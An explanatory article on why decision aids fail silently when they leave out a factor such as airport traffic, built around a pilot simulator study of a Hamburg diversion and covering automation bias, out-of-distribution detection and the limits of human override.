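# When a decision aid overlooks a factor: what people do if its top recommendation cannot be used

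## What it means for a decision aid to overlook a factor

A decision aid is software that evaluates options and recommends one, or ranks several, while a person makes the choice. Suppose a flight from Egypt is an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport there. The crew's decision aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. Many other Hamburg flights are also diverting to Hanover, which is about to run out of room. The aid has no data on traffic, so Hanover stays at the top of its list.

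*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) uses this case in a simulator experiment with airline pilots. The case comes from the experience of a pilot in earlier research, and Hanover did fill up in the real event. The aid has not malfunctioned, and every figure it displays about Hanover's runway and weather may be correct. On most days its recommendation would be good.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, defines such systems as computer tools that help people make better decisions "without necessarily making those decisions for them". Some only provide an editor or check a plan that the user has drawn up. A decision aid in the sense used for the Hamburg flight goes further and proposes an option, which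 is its recommendation. The technique behind it can be simple. The aid in the pilot experiment used no machine learning and scored each airport by a weighted sum of subscores for criteria such as remaining fuel.

Traffic was not part of that sum. It was an unmodelled factor, meaning something that affects how good an option is but is absent from the aid's inputs or rules. Such factors are common in ordinary work. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes software that recommends how long to hold a public transport vehicle so that services stay evenly spaced. According to the paper, staff write much of the current information on paper forms or pass it on by radio. This information is often critical to the decision, but the software can hardly access it. A controller who has just heard over the radio about a cancelled trip has private information,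 meaning facts available to the person but not to the aid.

A decision aid is brittle if it performs well in the situations its designers anticipated and poorly in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace brittleness to four causes. Designers cannot foresee every scenario. They may deliberately simplify the model because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. They may fail to predict how the system will behave in some situations, or they may implement the design wrongly. Either of the first two causes can leave a factor out of the model, so an omission may be an oversight or a choice. Hayes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for cases where a parameter missing from the model affects the solution. They regard some brittleness as inevitable because every model simplifies the world.

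A few more terms describe what happens when a brittle aid meets the wrong situation:

- A silent failure is a wrong or unusable output that comes with no error message, warning or drop in stated confidence. (Engineers of fault-tolerant computers also use the phrase for a system that stops producing output altogether, which is nearly the opposite.)
- An out-of-scope case is a situation for which nobody designed the aid, whether or not its inputs look unusual. The closure of Hamburg is one, although the data for Hanover look ordinary.
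- An override is a person's decision to depart from the recommendation.
- Fallback judgement is the person's own decision when the recommendation is missing, wrong or unusable.

People who override the aid still have to decide what to do instead. A crew that rejects Hanover, for example, must use fallback judgement to choose another airport. In driving automation, "fallback" can mean a response by either the driver or the automation, but fallback judgement is always made by a person.

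### Four ways an aid can be wrong

The Hamburg crew could receive bad advice, or none, for different reasons. The table lists four and illustrates the first three with invented failures of the same aid.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the crew see |
|---|---|---|
| The aid breaks visibly | The tablet freezes | No recommendation, and an obvious reason to decide without one |
| The aid has a software fault | A programming error makes the aid add fuel that it should subtract | A normal list, with a fuel figure that the aircraft's own instruments contradict |
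| The aid misjudges a factor that it includes | The aid uses a wind forecast for Hanover that turns out wrong | A normal list, which a fresh weather report contradicts |
| The aid works as designed but leaves a factor out | The aid has no data on traffic | A normal list on which every figure is correct |

A decision aid overlooks a factor when it fails in the way described in the bottom row. Testing the software against its specification can expose a programming error, but an aid with no data on traffic may pass every such test because its specification does not include traffic.

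Car safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise from insufficient specification or insufficient performance. A separate series covers malfunctions. ISO explains that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously even without the faults covered by that series. An omitted factor resembles an insufficient specification, and a misjudged one resembles insufficient performance. The match is loose because the standard concerns vehicle functions, including some that drive the car, while a decision aid only advises.

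It is sometimes unclear whether an aid misjudged a factor or left it out. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a route-planning aid that treated weather forecasts as reality. Its model included the weather but not the uncertainty of the forecast. One way to classify such cases is by what would fix the advice. The aid misjudged a factor if more accurate values for its existing inputs would be enough, and left one out if it needs a new input or rule. By that test, the route-planning aid overlooked uncertainty.

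An out-of-date record differs from an overlooked factor because the tool has a place for the fact but holds the wrong value. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benefits applicant whose record is stale, so that a tool called Avola works from wrong data. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes a related problem, the "runtime-value gap", in which a team knows that a dimension matters but lacks its value for the case in hand. When a factor is unmodelled, the aid lacks the dimension altogether. Stale data and an omitted factor can look alike to the person using the aid, so evidence about the first bears to some extent on the second. But a caseworker can at least see and question a stale entry, which isn't possible when the aid has no entry for a factor such as traffic.

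### Two situations for the user

The crew may already know that they cannot use the recommended airport, for example because an air traffic controller has told them that Hanover is full. They then have to find a replacement. Or Hanover may look usable when it isn't, and the crew must notice the problem before they can solve it.

Finding a replacement is harder than taking the next airport on the list. The aid ignored traffic when it ranked every airport, so the one after Hanover may be filling up too. A good option may also be missing from the top of the list. Pilots whom Zhang and colleagues consulted while designing the Hamburg case thought Berlin was a valid choice, but the aid did not recommend it because the weather there was slightly worse. The facts on the screen can still help, since the crew need the runway and fuel figures whichever airport they choose.

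Most experiments test whether people notice the overlooked factor. Layton and colleagues included a poor recommendation to find out whether pilots would use their own knowledge of uncertain forecasts to reject it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know only whether pilots would consider traffic, so they told those who asked about it, or who expected it to be manageable, that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

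This limits what we can learn from the results about fallback judgement. A count of people who accepted a bad recommendation mostly measures whether they detected the problem, not how well they decide once they know that the recommendation is useless. A pilot who flies to Hanover without considering traffic might have chosen an excellent alternative after a radio call about it, while someone else might spot the problem at once and then choose badly.

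### Overreliance and the direction of reasoning

Overreliance means following the aid when the person would have done better not to. A traveller overrelies on a journey planner if she takes the train it suggests even though a friend has told her that football crowds have packed the line. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting advice that would have helped. Good advice can have an unlucky result, so a bad outcome alone does not show that either error occurred. A person who checks a recommendation and then accepts it may have relied on it to the right degree.

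Psychologists have studied a related tendency called automation bias. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that this bias can produce. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a man misses a dental appointment because his phone gave no reminder, although the appointment card is on his fridge. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. For instance, a driver follows her navigation system past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

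Skitka measured both errors with 80 undergraduates, who watched gauges and a map while tracking a moving target in a simplified flight task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

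Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this well, because participants put its reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. The aid raised their overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. It helped on most events but hurt on the ones it got wrong, and an average over all events would have hidden that harm. The participants were students doing an artificial task, and the information that contradicted the aid was always on the same screen. The Hamburg crew have no traffic display, so they have to think of traffic unprompted or ask someone, which may well be harder.

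One omitted factor can lead to both errors in the same decision. The crew may not think about traffic because the aid doesn't show it, and then fly to Hanover because the aid recommends it. Flying there counts as a commission error only if they could have learned about the traffic some other way. If nobody could have told them, the advice was bad, but they neglected no available check.

How a person works through the decision may affect whether the missing factor comes to mind. In backward reasoning, a person starts from the recommended option and looks for reasons against it. For example, someone might see a restaurant app's top suggestion and check that the place is open and not too expensive. In forward reasoning, a person starts from the facts of the situation and works towards an option. The same diner might first consider who is coming, remember that one friend uses a wheelchair, and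 then look for a place without steps.

Many airlines train their pilots in a forward procedure. Zhang and colleagues describe one called FOR-DEC, in which pilots start with the facts, identify the options, weigh their risks and benefits, and then decide. A recommendation that appears at the start lets pilots skip the early steps. The worry about such backward reasoning is that a person checks the option against the criteria on the screen, which the aid has already applied. But a crew that starts with a recommendation, such as Hanover, could still ask where other flights are going.

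### The person in the loop

Designers know that their models are incomplete, so they usually let a person make the final decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who must act before the system can complete its task, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run by itself and can intervene. A decision aid normally has a human in the loop, because nothing happens until the person chooses.

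The arrangement makes sense because people can bring in facts that no designer listed, by picking up a radio message, remembering last year's closure or asking a colleague. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that if designers could reduce this kind of judgement to rules, they would probably have put them in the software already.

That argument shows that a person could catch an omission, but not how often people do. In the benefits example, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* points out that the safeguard depends on the caseworker noticing the stale record. If the caseworker misses it, the applicant may lose benefits they are entitled to, even though a human made the final decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) questions whether the phrase "human in the loop" suits such systems. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors,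 a controller and actuators form a circuit that a person can monitor and operate. A decision system often has no such circuit, because nobody routinely reports the outcome back to the sources of the information.

Clearer instructions to the person would help with some failures. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* objects that "keep a human in the loop" does not specify a task, and recommends naming the variable that the person must resolve. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) says that an aid should notify the operator when a situation is beyond its capability. Both proposals work best for limits that the designers know about. If no one thought of traffic during the design, neither would lead a crew to consider it.

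Early experiments had different results on whether people make up for what a decision aid overlooks. Smith and colleagues called the person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for brittleness and tested this safeguard with flight planners. They found that a poor recommendation could strongly influence a planner towards a poor decision if it came early in the planner's own evaluation. Hayes and colleagues looked for the same effect with Weasel, a tool that generates possible enemy courses of action for military analysts. They gave 18 members of the US armed forces three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

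Average quality in that scenario did not fall when participants used the tool. Three or five participants (the paper gives both numbers) repeated the tool's omission, compared with one who made the same mistake by hand. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the average. Hayes and colleagues suggest another reason why the flight-planning result was different: a single risky recommendation may be more dangerous than an incomplete set of options.

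## Why the aid gives no warning

The aid in the Hamburg case cannot warn the crew when it recommends a full airport. It would have to compute the warning from the same data as the recommendation, and those data can be identical whether Hanover is empty or full. This is true of any decision aid with an unmodelled factor, whatever technique the designers used.

### The argument step by step

Let *x* stand for the recorded inputs, such as weather, runway length and remaining fuel, and let *u* stand for a factor that nobody records, such as traffic. The true value of an option *a*, V(*a*, *x*, *u*), depends on both, but the aid's score, S(*a*, *x*), depends only on *x*.

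1. On nearly all days *u* has its usual value, *u*₀. The designers adjust the score until S(*a*, *x*) is close to V(*a*, *x*, *u*₀). The aid does well in testing because *u* has its usual value then too.
2. An event changes *u* to *u*₁. The true value of the option becomes V(*a*, *x*, *u*₁), which may be much lower. The score stays where it was because *u* does not appear in it.
3. A confidence figure, an alarm for unusual inputs and a rule for withholding a recommendation are also functions of *x*. For any given *x*, each produces the result that it would have produced the day before.
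4. The inputs vary from day to day. If they vary in the same way under *u*₁ as under *u*₀, then so does everything that the software computes from them. An alarm that sounds on 1 per cent of ordinary days will sound on 1 per cent of the affected days.

Such an alarm is as likely to sound when Hanover is empty as when it is full, so whether it sounds should not change anyone's estimate of the traffic there.

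A confidence figure can mislead even if it was accurate for years. Suppose an aid displays 95 per cent for an option that succeeded in 95 per cent of past cases with similar inputs. After *u* changes, the option might succeed in only 10 per cent of cases, but the aid still displays 95 per cent.

Adding more software of the same kind does not help. The amount of disagreement between several models run on the same case, which designers sometimes treat as a sign of doubt, also depends only on *x*. Random numbers inside the software do not help either if they are unrelated to *u*.

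The argument holds only if the change in *u* leaves the aid's inputs unchanged and the aid receives no information about how its recommendations turned out. If Hanover turned away three flights and someone entered the refusals, the software would have evidence of a problem, but too late to help those three crews.

### A monitor that missed the change

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it as a change in how labels relate to inputs while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. In a covariate shift, the inputs themselves change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. A rise in traffic that does not appear in the recorded data is a concept shift for the aid, because the same weather and runway figures now go with a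 different outcome.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on this kind of change. They designed it for prior-fitted networks, which take in a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Given a batch of new, unlabelled cases, the monitor briefly retrains the last stage of the model to stay correct on a few familiar cases with known labels while contradicting the model's first predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the error on the familiar cases stays fairly high. If the new cases are different, the retraining can satisfy both goals, so an unusually low error on the familiar cases sets off the alarm.

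Nguyen and colleagues produced a concept shift by leaving the inputs unchanged and swapping the labels according to a fixed scheme. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. They scored how well the monitor separated shifted batches from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On nine of the ten datasets, the score was within 0.03 of the score with no shift.

Another test changed only how common each label was. This barely affected accuracy, but the monitor scored 0.92 or higher on seven of the ten datasets. It responded to changes in the inputs whether or not they did harm.

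The label-swapping test is artificial. It used two runs per dataset and a harsher change than most workplaces will see, so we cannot use it to estimate how often silent failures occur in practice. But it does show how far accuracy can collapse while a purpose-built monitor stays at its baseline. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no monitor that works without labels could have detected these shifts.

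### When the factor leaves traces

The tenth dataset was an exception. The monitor's score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the researchers' sampling method had also slightly altered the inputs. The monitor detected that change, not the change in the labels.

Omitted factors often have side effects of this kind. A storm that closes Hamburg and fills Hanover would show up in the weather data. If a power cut closed Hamburg instead, the aid might still have data on the closure. If it records why a crew is diverting, "Hamburg closed" will tend to coincide with heavy traffic at Hanover, while "passenger ill" will not.

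A trace helps only if the software uses it correctly. An alarm for unusual inputs might go off because airport closures are rare, without showing that traffic is the problem or which airports are filling up. The aid needs a rule that links the closure to a lower score for Hanover. Someone who has thought of traffic could write that rule, or the designers could derive it from records of what happened to flights after earlier closures. Without such a rule, the recommendation stays the same even though the trace is in the data.

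### What detectors of unusual inputs can and cannot do

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs that come from a different distribution than the one the designers used. They suit cases where *x* itself is strange. If a faulty sensor reports a wind of 400 knots at Hanover, even a simple range check will catch it. Such a detector cannot catch the out-of-scope case in which Hanover has normal weather but no free parking stands.

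Recent work finds that detectors have trouble even with unusual inputs. Many rely on the model's own uncertainty, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the labels in its training data, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty may be high for a familiar but ambiguous input, which causes a false alarm. It may also be low for an input from outside the training distribution that the model confidently misclassifies, so the detector misses it. Detectors that use a model's internal features can also fail, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have very similar features. The paper concludes that the whole approach is flawed and has no easy fix.

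*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. Perfect detection is still impossible in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, but the paper identifies conditions under which a program can learn to separate them and gives algorithms for doing so. If an unmodelled factor leaves no trace, the two distributions of *x* are identical, which is the extreme case of overlap.

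Nguyen and colleagues' proof that their monitor works applies only to very large shifts, and the condition it needs did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. In one set-up, the monitor also gave no alarm for only half of the harmless shifts, on average. Requiring a drop in the model's confidence before sounding the alarm raised that share to 83 per cent, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80 to 77 per cent. That is a good trade in their tests, but if the model is overconfident, this requirement could suppress alarms that should have sounded.

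These studies concern trained models, but the aid in the pilot experiment used a weighted sum. The formal argument applies to both because a weighted sum of recorded inputs is also a function of *x*.

### One event can spoil several options

Suppose a decision aid scores three airports at 0.88, 0.74 and 0.70. Each score is the value, from 0 to 1, of landing at that airport if it accepts the flight. Acceptance is practically certain on ordinary days, so the designers left the chance of acceptance out of the scores. Then a large airport nearby closes, and that chance drops at all three. For simplicity, a refusal is worth 0.

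| Airport | Aid's score | Chance of acceptance after the event | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.088 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.444 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The expected value is the score multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The best airport is now C, and the true order is the reverse of the displayed one. Suppose also that the aid withholds its recommendation whenever the top two scores are within 0.05 of each other. The gap between A and B is 0.14 both before and after the event, so the aid still displays its recommendation.

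A crew who learn that A is full may simply move to B. This is better than insisting on A but 0.186 worse than choosing C. The mistake is easy to make because B looks like the natural replacement on the list. The factor that the aid leaves out matters more to the choice between B and C than all the factors it includes, because their chances of acceptance differ by 0.3 while their scores differ by 0.04.

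One event can harm several options because it sends many people to the same alternatives. Airports near the closed one are convenient for many flights, and the features that earn an airport a high score may attract other crews too. Similarly, when a railway line closes, the next-best route could become crowded because everyone's journey planner suggests it.

### How much doubt justifies leaving the recommendation

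Usually the crew do not know that A is full. They only suspect it, and have to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on. Let *q* be the probability that A refuses them, and suppose that C is still worth 0.63. Flying to A is worth 0.88 × (1 − *q*), so leaving A for C pays when

0.88 × (1 − *q*) < 0.63.

Dividing both sides by 0.88 gives 1 − *q* < 0.716, so *q* must exceed about 0.28. Overriding the aid is worthwhile once the crew think the chance of a refusal is above about 28 per cent, even though A would still probably accept them.

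The threshold for leaving A depends on the alternative. If the crew consider only B, which is worth 0.444, they should stay with A until the chance of a refusal reaches about 50 per cent. It also depends on how bad a refusal is. Suppose a refused crew has enough fuel to go elsewhere, so that a refusal at either A or C is worth 0.4. C is then worth 0.67, and the threshold rises to about 44 per cent.

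The crew may have a third choice, which is to call A and ask. If A has room they go there, and if it doesn't they go to C. With a call that costs 0.01 on the same scale, the expected values are:

| Chance that A refuses | Fly to A without asking | Fly to C without asking | Call A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.871 | 0.63 | 0.868 |
| 10% | 0.792 | 0.63 | 0.845 |
| 28% | 0.634 | 0.63 | 0.800 |
| 60% | 0.352 | 0.63 | 0.720 |
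| 90% | 0.088 | 0.63 | 0.645 |

Compared with flying straight to A, calling first avoids a loss of 0.63 whenever A would have refused, so on average it gains 0.63 × *q* minus the penalty for calling. Compared with flying straight to C, it gains 0.25 × (1 − *q*) minus the same penalty, because the crew get the better airport whenever A has room. If the penalty is 0.01, calling is the best choice for any *q* between about 1.6 and 96 per cent. It helps most near the 28 per cent threshold, where the crew would otherwise find it hardest to choose.

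These figures assume that the answer is reliable and that C's value is still 0.63 after A has refused. If the same event is filling both airports, C's value may be lower, and the crew should ask about C as well. A slow call on a flight that is short of fuel could also lose far more than 0.01.

A crew can benefit from calling without a precise estimate of *q*, but only if they suspect that something is wrong. If A refuses only one diverted flight in 500 on ordinary days, calling before every diversion is not worthwhile. Calling becomes worthwhile when something raises the crew's estimate, such as news that the nearby airport has closed. The aid cannot supply that estimate because *q* depends on traffic.

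### Why designers cannot list everything

Adding acceptance to the aid would still leave out many other things that can make an airport unusable, such as a strike by ground staff, a security alert or a burst water main in the terminal. No one can list all the preconditions of an action, a difficulty that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Adding further conditions soon makes the rule for using the boat too cumbersome to apply, and people can still think of more.

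McCarthy responded by developing a form of reasoning in which a program assumes there is no obstacle unless its stored facts imply one. Most decision aids implicitly do something similar, treating an airport as usable unless a recorded input rules it out. This default is sensible because the aid could hardly recommend anything without it. However, it leads to the same conclusion whether there is no obstacle or merely no record of one.

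The number of possible combinations also makes it hard to use every relevant factor. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) uses life insurance as an example. An insurer could estimate Meehl's risk of dying within a year from his age, sex and race. A damaged heart valve would raise the estimate, daily walks would lower it, and an enlarged heart chamber would raise it again. But each new fact defines a smaller group of similar people. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 groups, so 10,000 past cases would leave fewer than ten per group on average. Insurers therefore stop well before they have used every relevant fact.

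Grove and Meehl argue that rare facts are not always safe to ignore, because many different ones, taken together, can affect a sizeable share of cases. For example, if 100 independent factors could each upset a recommendation, and each arises once in 1,000 decisions, at least one will arise in about 9.5 per cent of decisions.

### The broken leg

Meehl described the best-known example of a rare but decisive fact in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In the version he and Grove give, a sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. It gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, and nobody would keep trusting its figure.

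Meehl also used the example, which seems to justify overrides, as a warning that people who make predictions for a living tend to see such exceptions too often. A parole board may decide that a prisoner's new girlfriend makes him an exception to the statistics, though neither her influence on him nor its effect on reoffending is certain. Anyone can verify a broken leg by looking, and everyone knows that a hip cast limits mobility. Grove and Meehl argue that for most of the exceptions people claim when predicting behaviour, neither the fact nor its effect is that certain.

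Their evidence comes from 136 studies that compared human judgement with prediction by a mechanical method, such as a formula or table. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the humans were clearly better in eight. In most of the studies, the humans had all the data that went into the formula and more. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after reading a long file on each student and interviewing them. An equation that used only a test score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

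Grove and Meehl infer from such results that overrides tend to be wrong. Suppose that a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. They are equally accurate on the other 80, so whichever is right more often in the 20 disagreements is more accurate overall. A clinician who was right in 12 of them would beat the formula by four cases. Since clinicians rarely beat the formula, they must rarely be right in more than half of their disagreements with it. Grove and Meehl say people miss this because they remember the mistakes an override would have prevented and forget those it would have caused.

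The inference is weaker than it appears. When the two methods are equally accurate, the same arithmetic implies that the clinician was right in about half of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl also acknowledge that many disagreements do not involve special facts. A clinician may weigh the usual facts badly or inconsistently, and those errors could hide a smaller number of sound overrides. Discouraging people from acting on broken legs might then make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. If research did show that overrides based on special facts improve predictions, they would teach clinicians that the formula generally does better and that they should set a high threshold for departing from it.

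A count of correct predictions also doesn't measure whether an override was worth making. In the airport example, a crew who put the chance of a refusal at 40 per cent should go to C instead of A, because a refusal is much worse than an unnecessary trip to C. If their estimate is accurate, A would have had room for them in 60 per cent of such cases, and a simple tally would count those overrides as mistakes even though the decisions were sound.

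Meehl's distinction is useful in the Hamburg case. A controller's message that Hanover is full is like the hip cast, because it is reliable and its consequence is clear. A pilot's hunch that Hanover must be busy is closer to the parole board's reasoning, but the pilot, unlike the board, can check by radio.

### What adding a factor solves

Designers should still fix known gaps. If several crews have found Hanover full, adding an input for airport capacity would clearly improve the aid. The aid could then lower Hanover's score the next time the airport is full, and the crew would no longer need to think of traffic themselves. Designers may remove a large share of the risk by starting with the factors that arise most often or do the most damage.

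The new input needs current data and a sensible rule for how much it should count. Last year's capacity figure would not help on the day of a power cut, and might reassure a crew who would otherwise have called. Rare events also provide few past cases for working out the rule.

If designers added ten of the 100 equally rare factors in the earlier illustration to the model, the share of decisions affected by at least one missing factor would fall only from 9.5 to 8.6 per cent. The aid would still give no warning when one of the other 90 arose. Its better record might even make users less likely to look for exceptions, depending on how they respond to reliable advice.

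Designers can also show users what the model assumes. Hayes and colleagues did this with Weasel, the tool for military analysts. Its users can read the fixed rules that restrict the enemy plans it generates, and can switch three other assumptions on or off, one of which is that the enemy will cover every approach. This gives analysts specific assumptions to question, but Hayes and colleagues left open whether displaying the rules helps people recognise the tool's limits.

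With a permanent notice that "this ranking ignores traffic", the crew would at least know what the aid leaves out. But the notice would be the same on a quiet day as on the day Hanover filled up, so the crew would still have to judge when the omission mattered.

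## Airline pilots and an airport that was filling up

Before the flights, Zhang and colleagues gave all the pilots in their simulator a general notice of this kind, telling them that the AI used only the information in its table. The table did not include traffic. When Hamburg closed, six of the eight pilots who had the AI's recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic. Only one of the eight pilots who had the same table without the AI did so. Few experiments have tested professionals on an aid with this sort of gap, but with eight pilots in each group, the result depends a good deal on a few individual decisions.

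The 32 pilots, thirty first officers and two captains, flew for four German airlines. Their median age was 31, and they had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Diversions are rare, and ten of the pilots had never carried one out. Each sat alone at a desktop flight simulator, next to a tablet that ran the decision aid, and thought aloud while deciding where to land. The researchers encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight and to mention whom they would contact, such as their airline or air traffic control. The pilots announced their choice but did not fly to the airport.

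### Four versions of the aid

Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with columns for runway, weather and operational information, flying time and remaining fuel. The versions differed in what the software did with these facts, and when.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not available | Plain table |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table in the AI's order, up to three recommended airports, highlights, criteria that pilots can edit |
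| Continuous hints | Table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendations |
| Both | Table with highlights | As in the version with recommendations |

A yellow highlight marks a criterion that an airport barely meets, and a red one marks a criterion it fails. In the version with continuous hints, the highlights are the only help the AI gives. They appear during normal flight, so pilots can monitor the surrounding airports before anything goes wrong, and they change once the pilot selects a type of emergency. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots may need no highlight on an ordinary flight but could be critical after an engine failure. Zhang and colleagues call this design continuous support, and they expected it to encourage forward reasoning because pilots would already know the situation when the emergency came. They built the combined version to find out whether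 pilots prepared this way could also make good use of a recommendation.

The researchers tuned the weighted sum behind the recommendations by hand. Its subscores subtract more for falling short of a criterion than they add for exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose, in an invented example with equal weights, that a surplus of one unit adds 1 point and a shortfall of one unit subtracts 3. An airport that exceeds two criteria by one unit each scores 2. Another airport exceeds the first criterion by four units but misses the second by one, so it scores 4 − 3 = 1. If surpluses and shortfalls counted equally, the second airport would win by 3 to 2. This scoring favours airports that meet every criterion. That is sensible for safety, but it counts heavily against an airport with one small defect, such as Berlin, which had a slightly wet runway.

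### Two diversions before Hamburg

Every pilot went through the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, and the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers wanted an easy case to establish some trust in the aid, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the aid recommended Casablanca. Thirty-one pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. The researchers had expected some resistance because four pilots in a focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife.

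The AI's recommendation probably made little difference, since seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose Casablanca. Without that comparison, the near-unanimous agreement among pilots with AI could easily be mistaken for overreliance, because other pilots had advised against the recommended airport. The focus group's four members turned out to be a poor guide to what their colleagues would do.

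By the time Hamburg closed, the pilots with recommendations had seen the aid make two suggestions that nearly everyone found acceptable. A real aid would build trust in much the same way, over many more flights. Because the order was fixed, the study cannot separate the effect of a recommendation alone from the effect of one that follows two good ones.

In the Hamburg scenario, nothing was wrong with the aircraft, and the pilots could take their time. The researchers gave Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly unfavourable but workable weather to make Hanover look better at first glance. Pilots who asked which airports the airline preferred were told Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Everyone who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was filling up and went elsewhere. Pilots whose final choice was Hanover had therefore not considered traffic, and the researchers counted that choice as overreliance.

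### What the pilots chose

| Version | Chose Hanover | Named traffic as a reason to avoid it | Chose another airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Berlin 7 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | Düsseldorf 1, Frankfurt 1 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | Berlin 4 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Berlin 3, Düsseldorf 1, Cologne 1 |

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the plain table using the relative risk, which is the share of pilots who chose Hanover with the AI version divided by the share who chose it with the table. For recommendations, this is 6/8 divided by 1/8, or 6. The p value is the probability of an increase at least this large if the version made no difference.

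| Compared with no AI | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 | 0.92 to 39.18 | 0.02 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 0.56 to 28.40 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 | 0.39 to 23.07 | 0.28 |

The figures for recommendations look contradictory because the interval includes a relative risk of 1, meaning no effect, yet a p value of 0.02 normally counts as significant. This is partly because the researchers used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which tests only for an increase, while the interval allows for error in both directions. The interval also relies on an approximation that works poorly when one group contains a single case. Fisher's test needs no such approximation, and its two-sided form gives a p value of 0.04.

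The researchers had predicted an increase, which makes the one-sided test defensible. But they made three comparisons, and multiplying the p value by three, the simplest correction for that, raises it to 0.06. Even without that correction, one pilot choosing differently could have raised the one-sided p value above 0.05. It would have been 0.07 if a second pilot without AI had chosen Hanover, and 0.06 if one fewer pilot with recommendations had done so. These recalculations use the published counts and do not appear in the original paper. On balance, the data favour the view that this version of the aid led more pilots to overlook traffic. The size of the increase is very uncertain, since a true ratio of 2 would fit the data about as well as a ratio of 20.

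It is much less clear that continuous hints protect pilots from the error. Three pilots chose Hanover with the combined version and six with recommendations alone. If the two versions were equally risky, about 16 per cent of such experiments would still favour the combined version by at least that much. A study would need nearly 30 pilots per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, restating the pilot results, credits continuous hints with less overreliance than recommendations, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Four pilots chose Hanover with hints alone, compared with six with recommendations alone, and chance would produce a gap that large about 30 per cent of the time.

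Some pilots avoided Hanover without noticing the traffic. Two pilots without AI and one with continuous hints preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer, and never discussed Hanover in depth. Counting only the pilots who named traffic shrinks the gap between the plain table and the recommendations from five pilots to three, with a one-sided p value of 0.16. This count may be unfair to pilots who settled on Berlin early, because they had no reason to ask how busy Hanover was. Even so, three of the eight pilots without AI gave no sign of having thought about traffic, although the focus group had raised it unprompted, so some of the oversight would have happened without any recommendation.

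### Other reasons to choose Hanover

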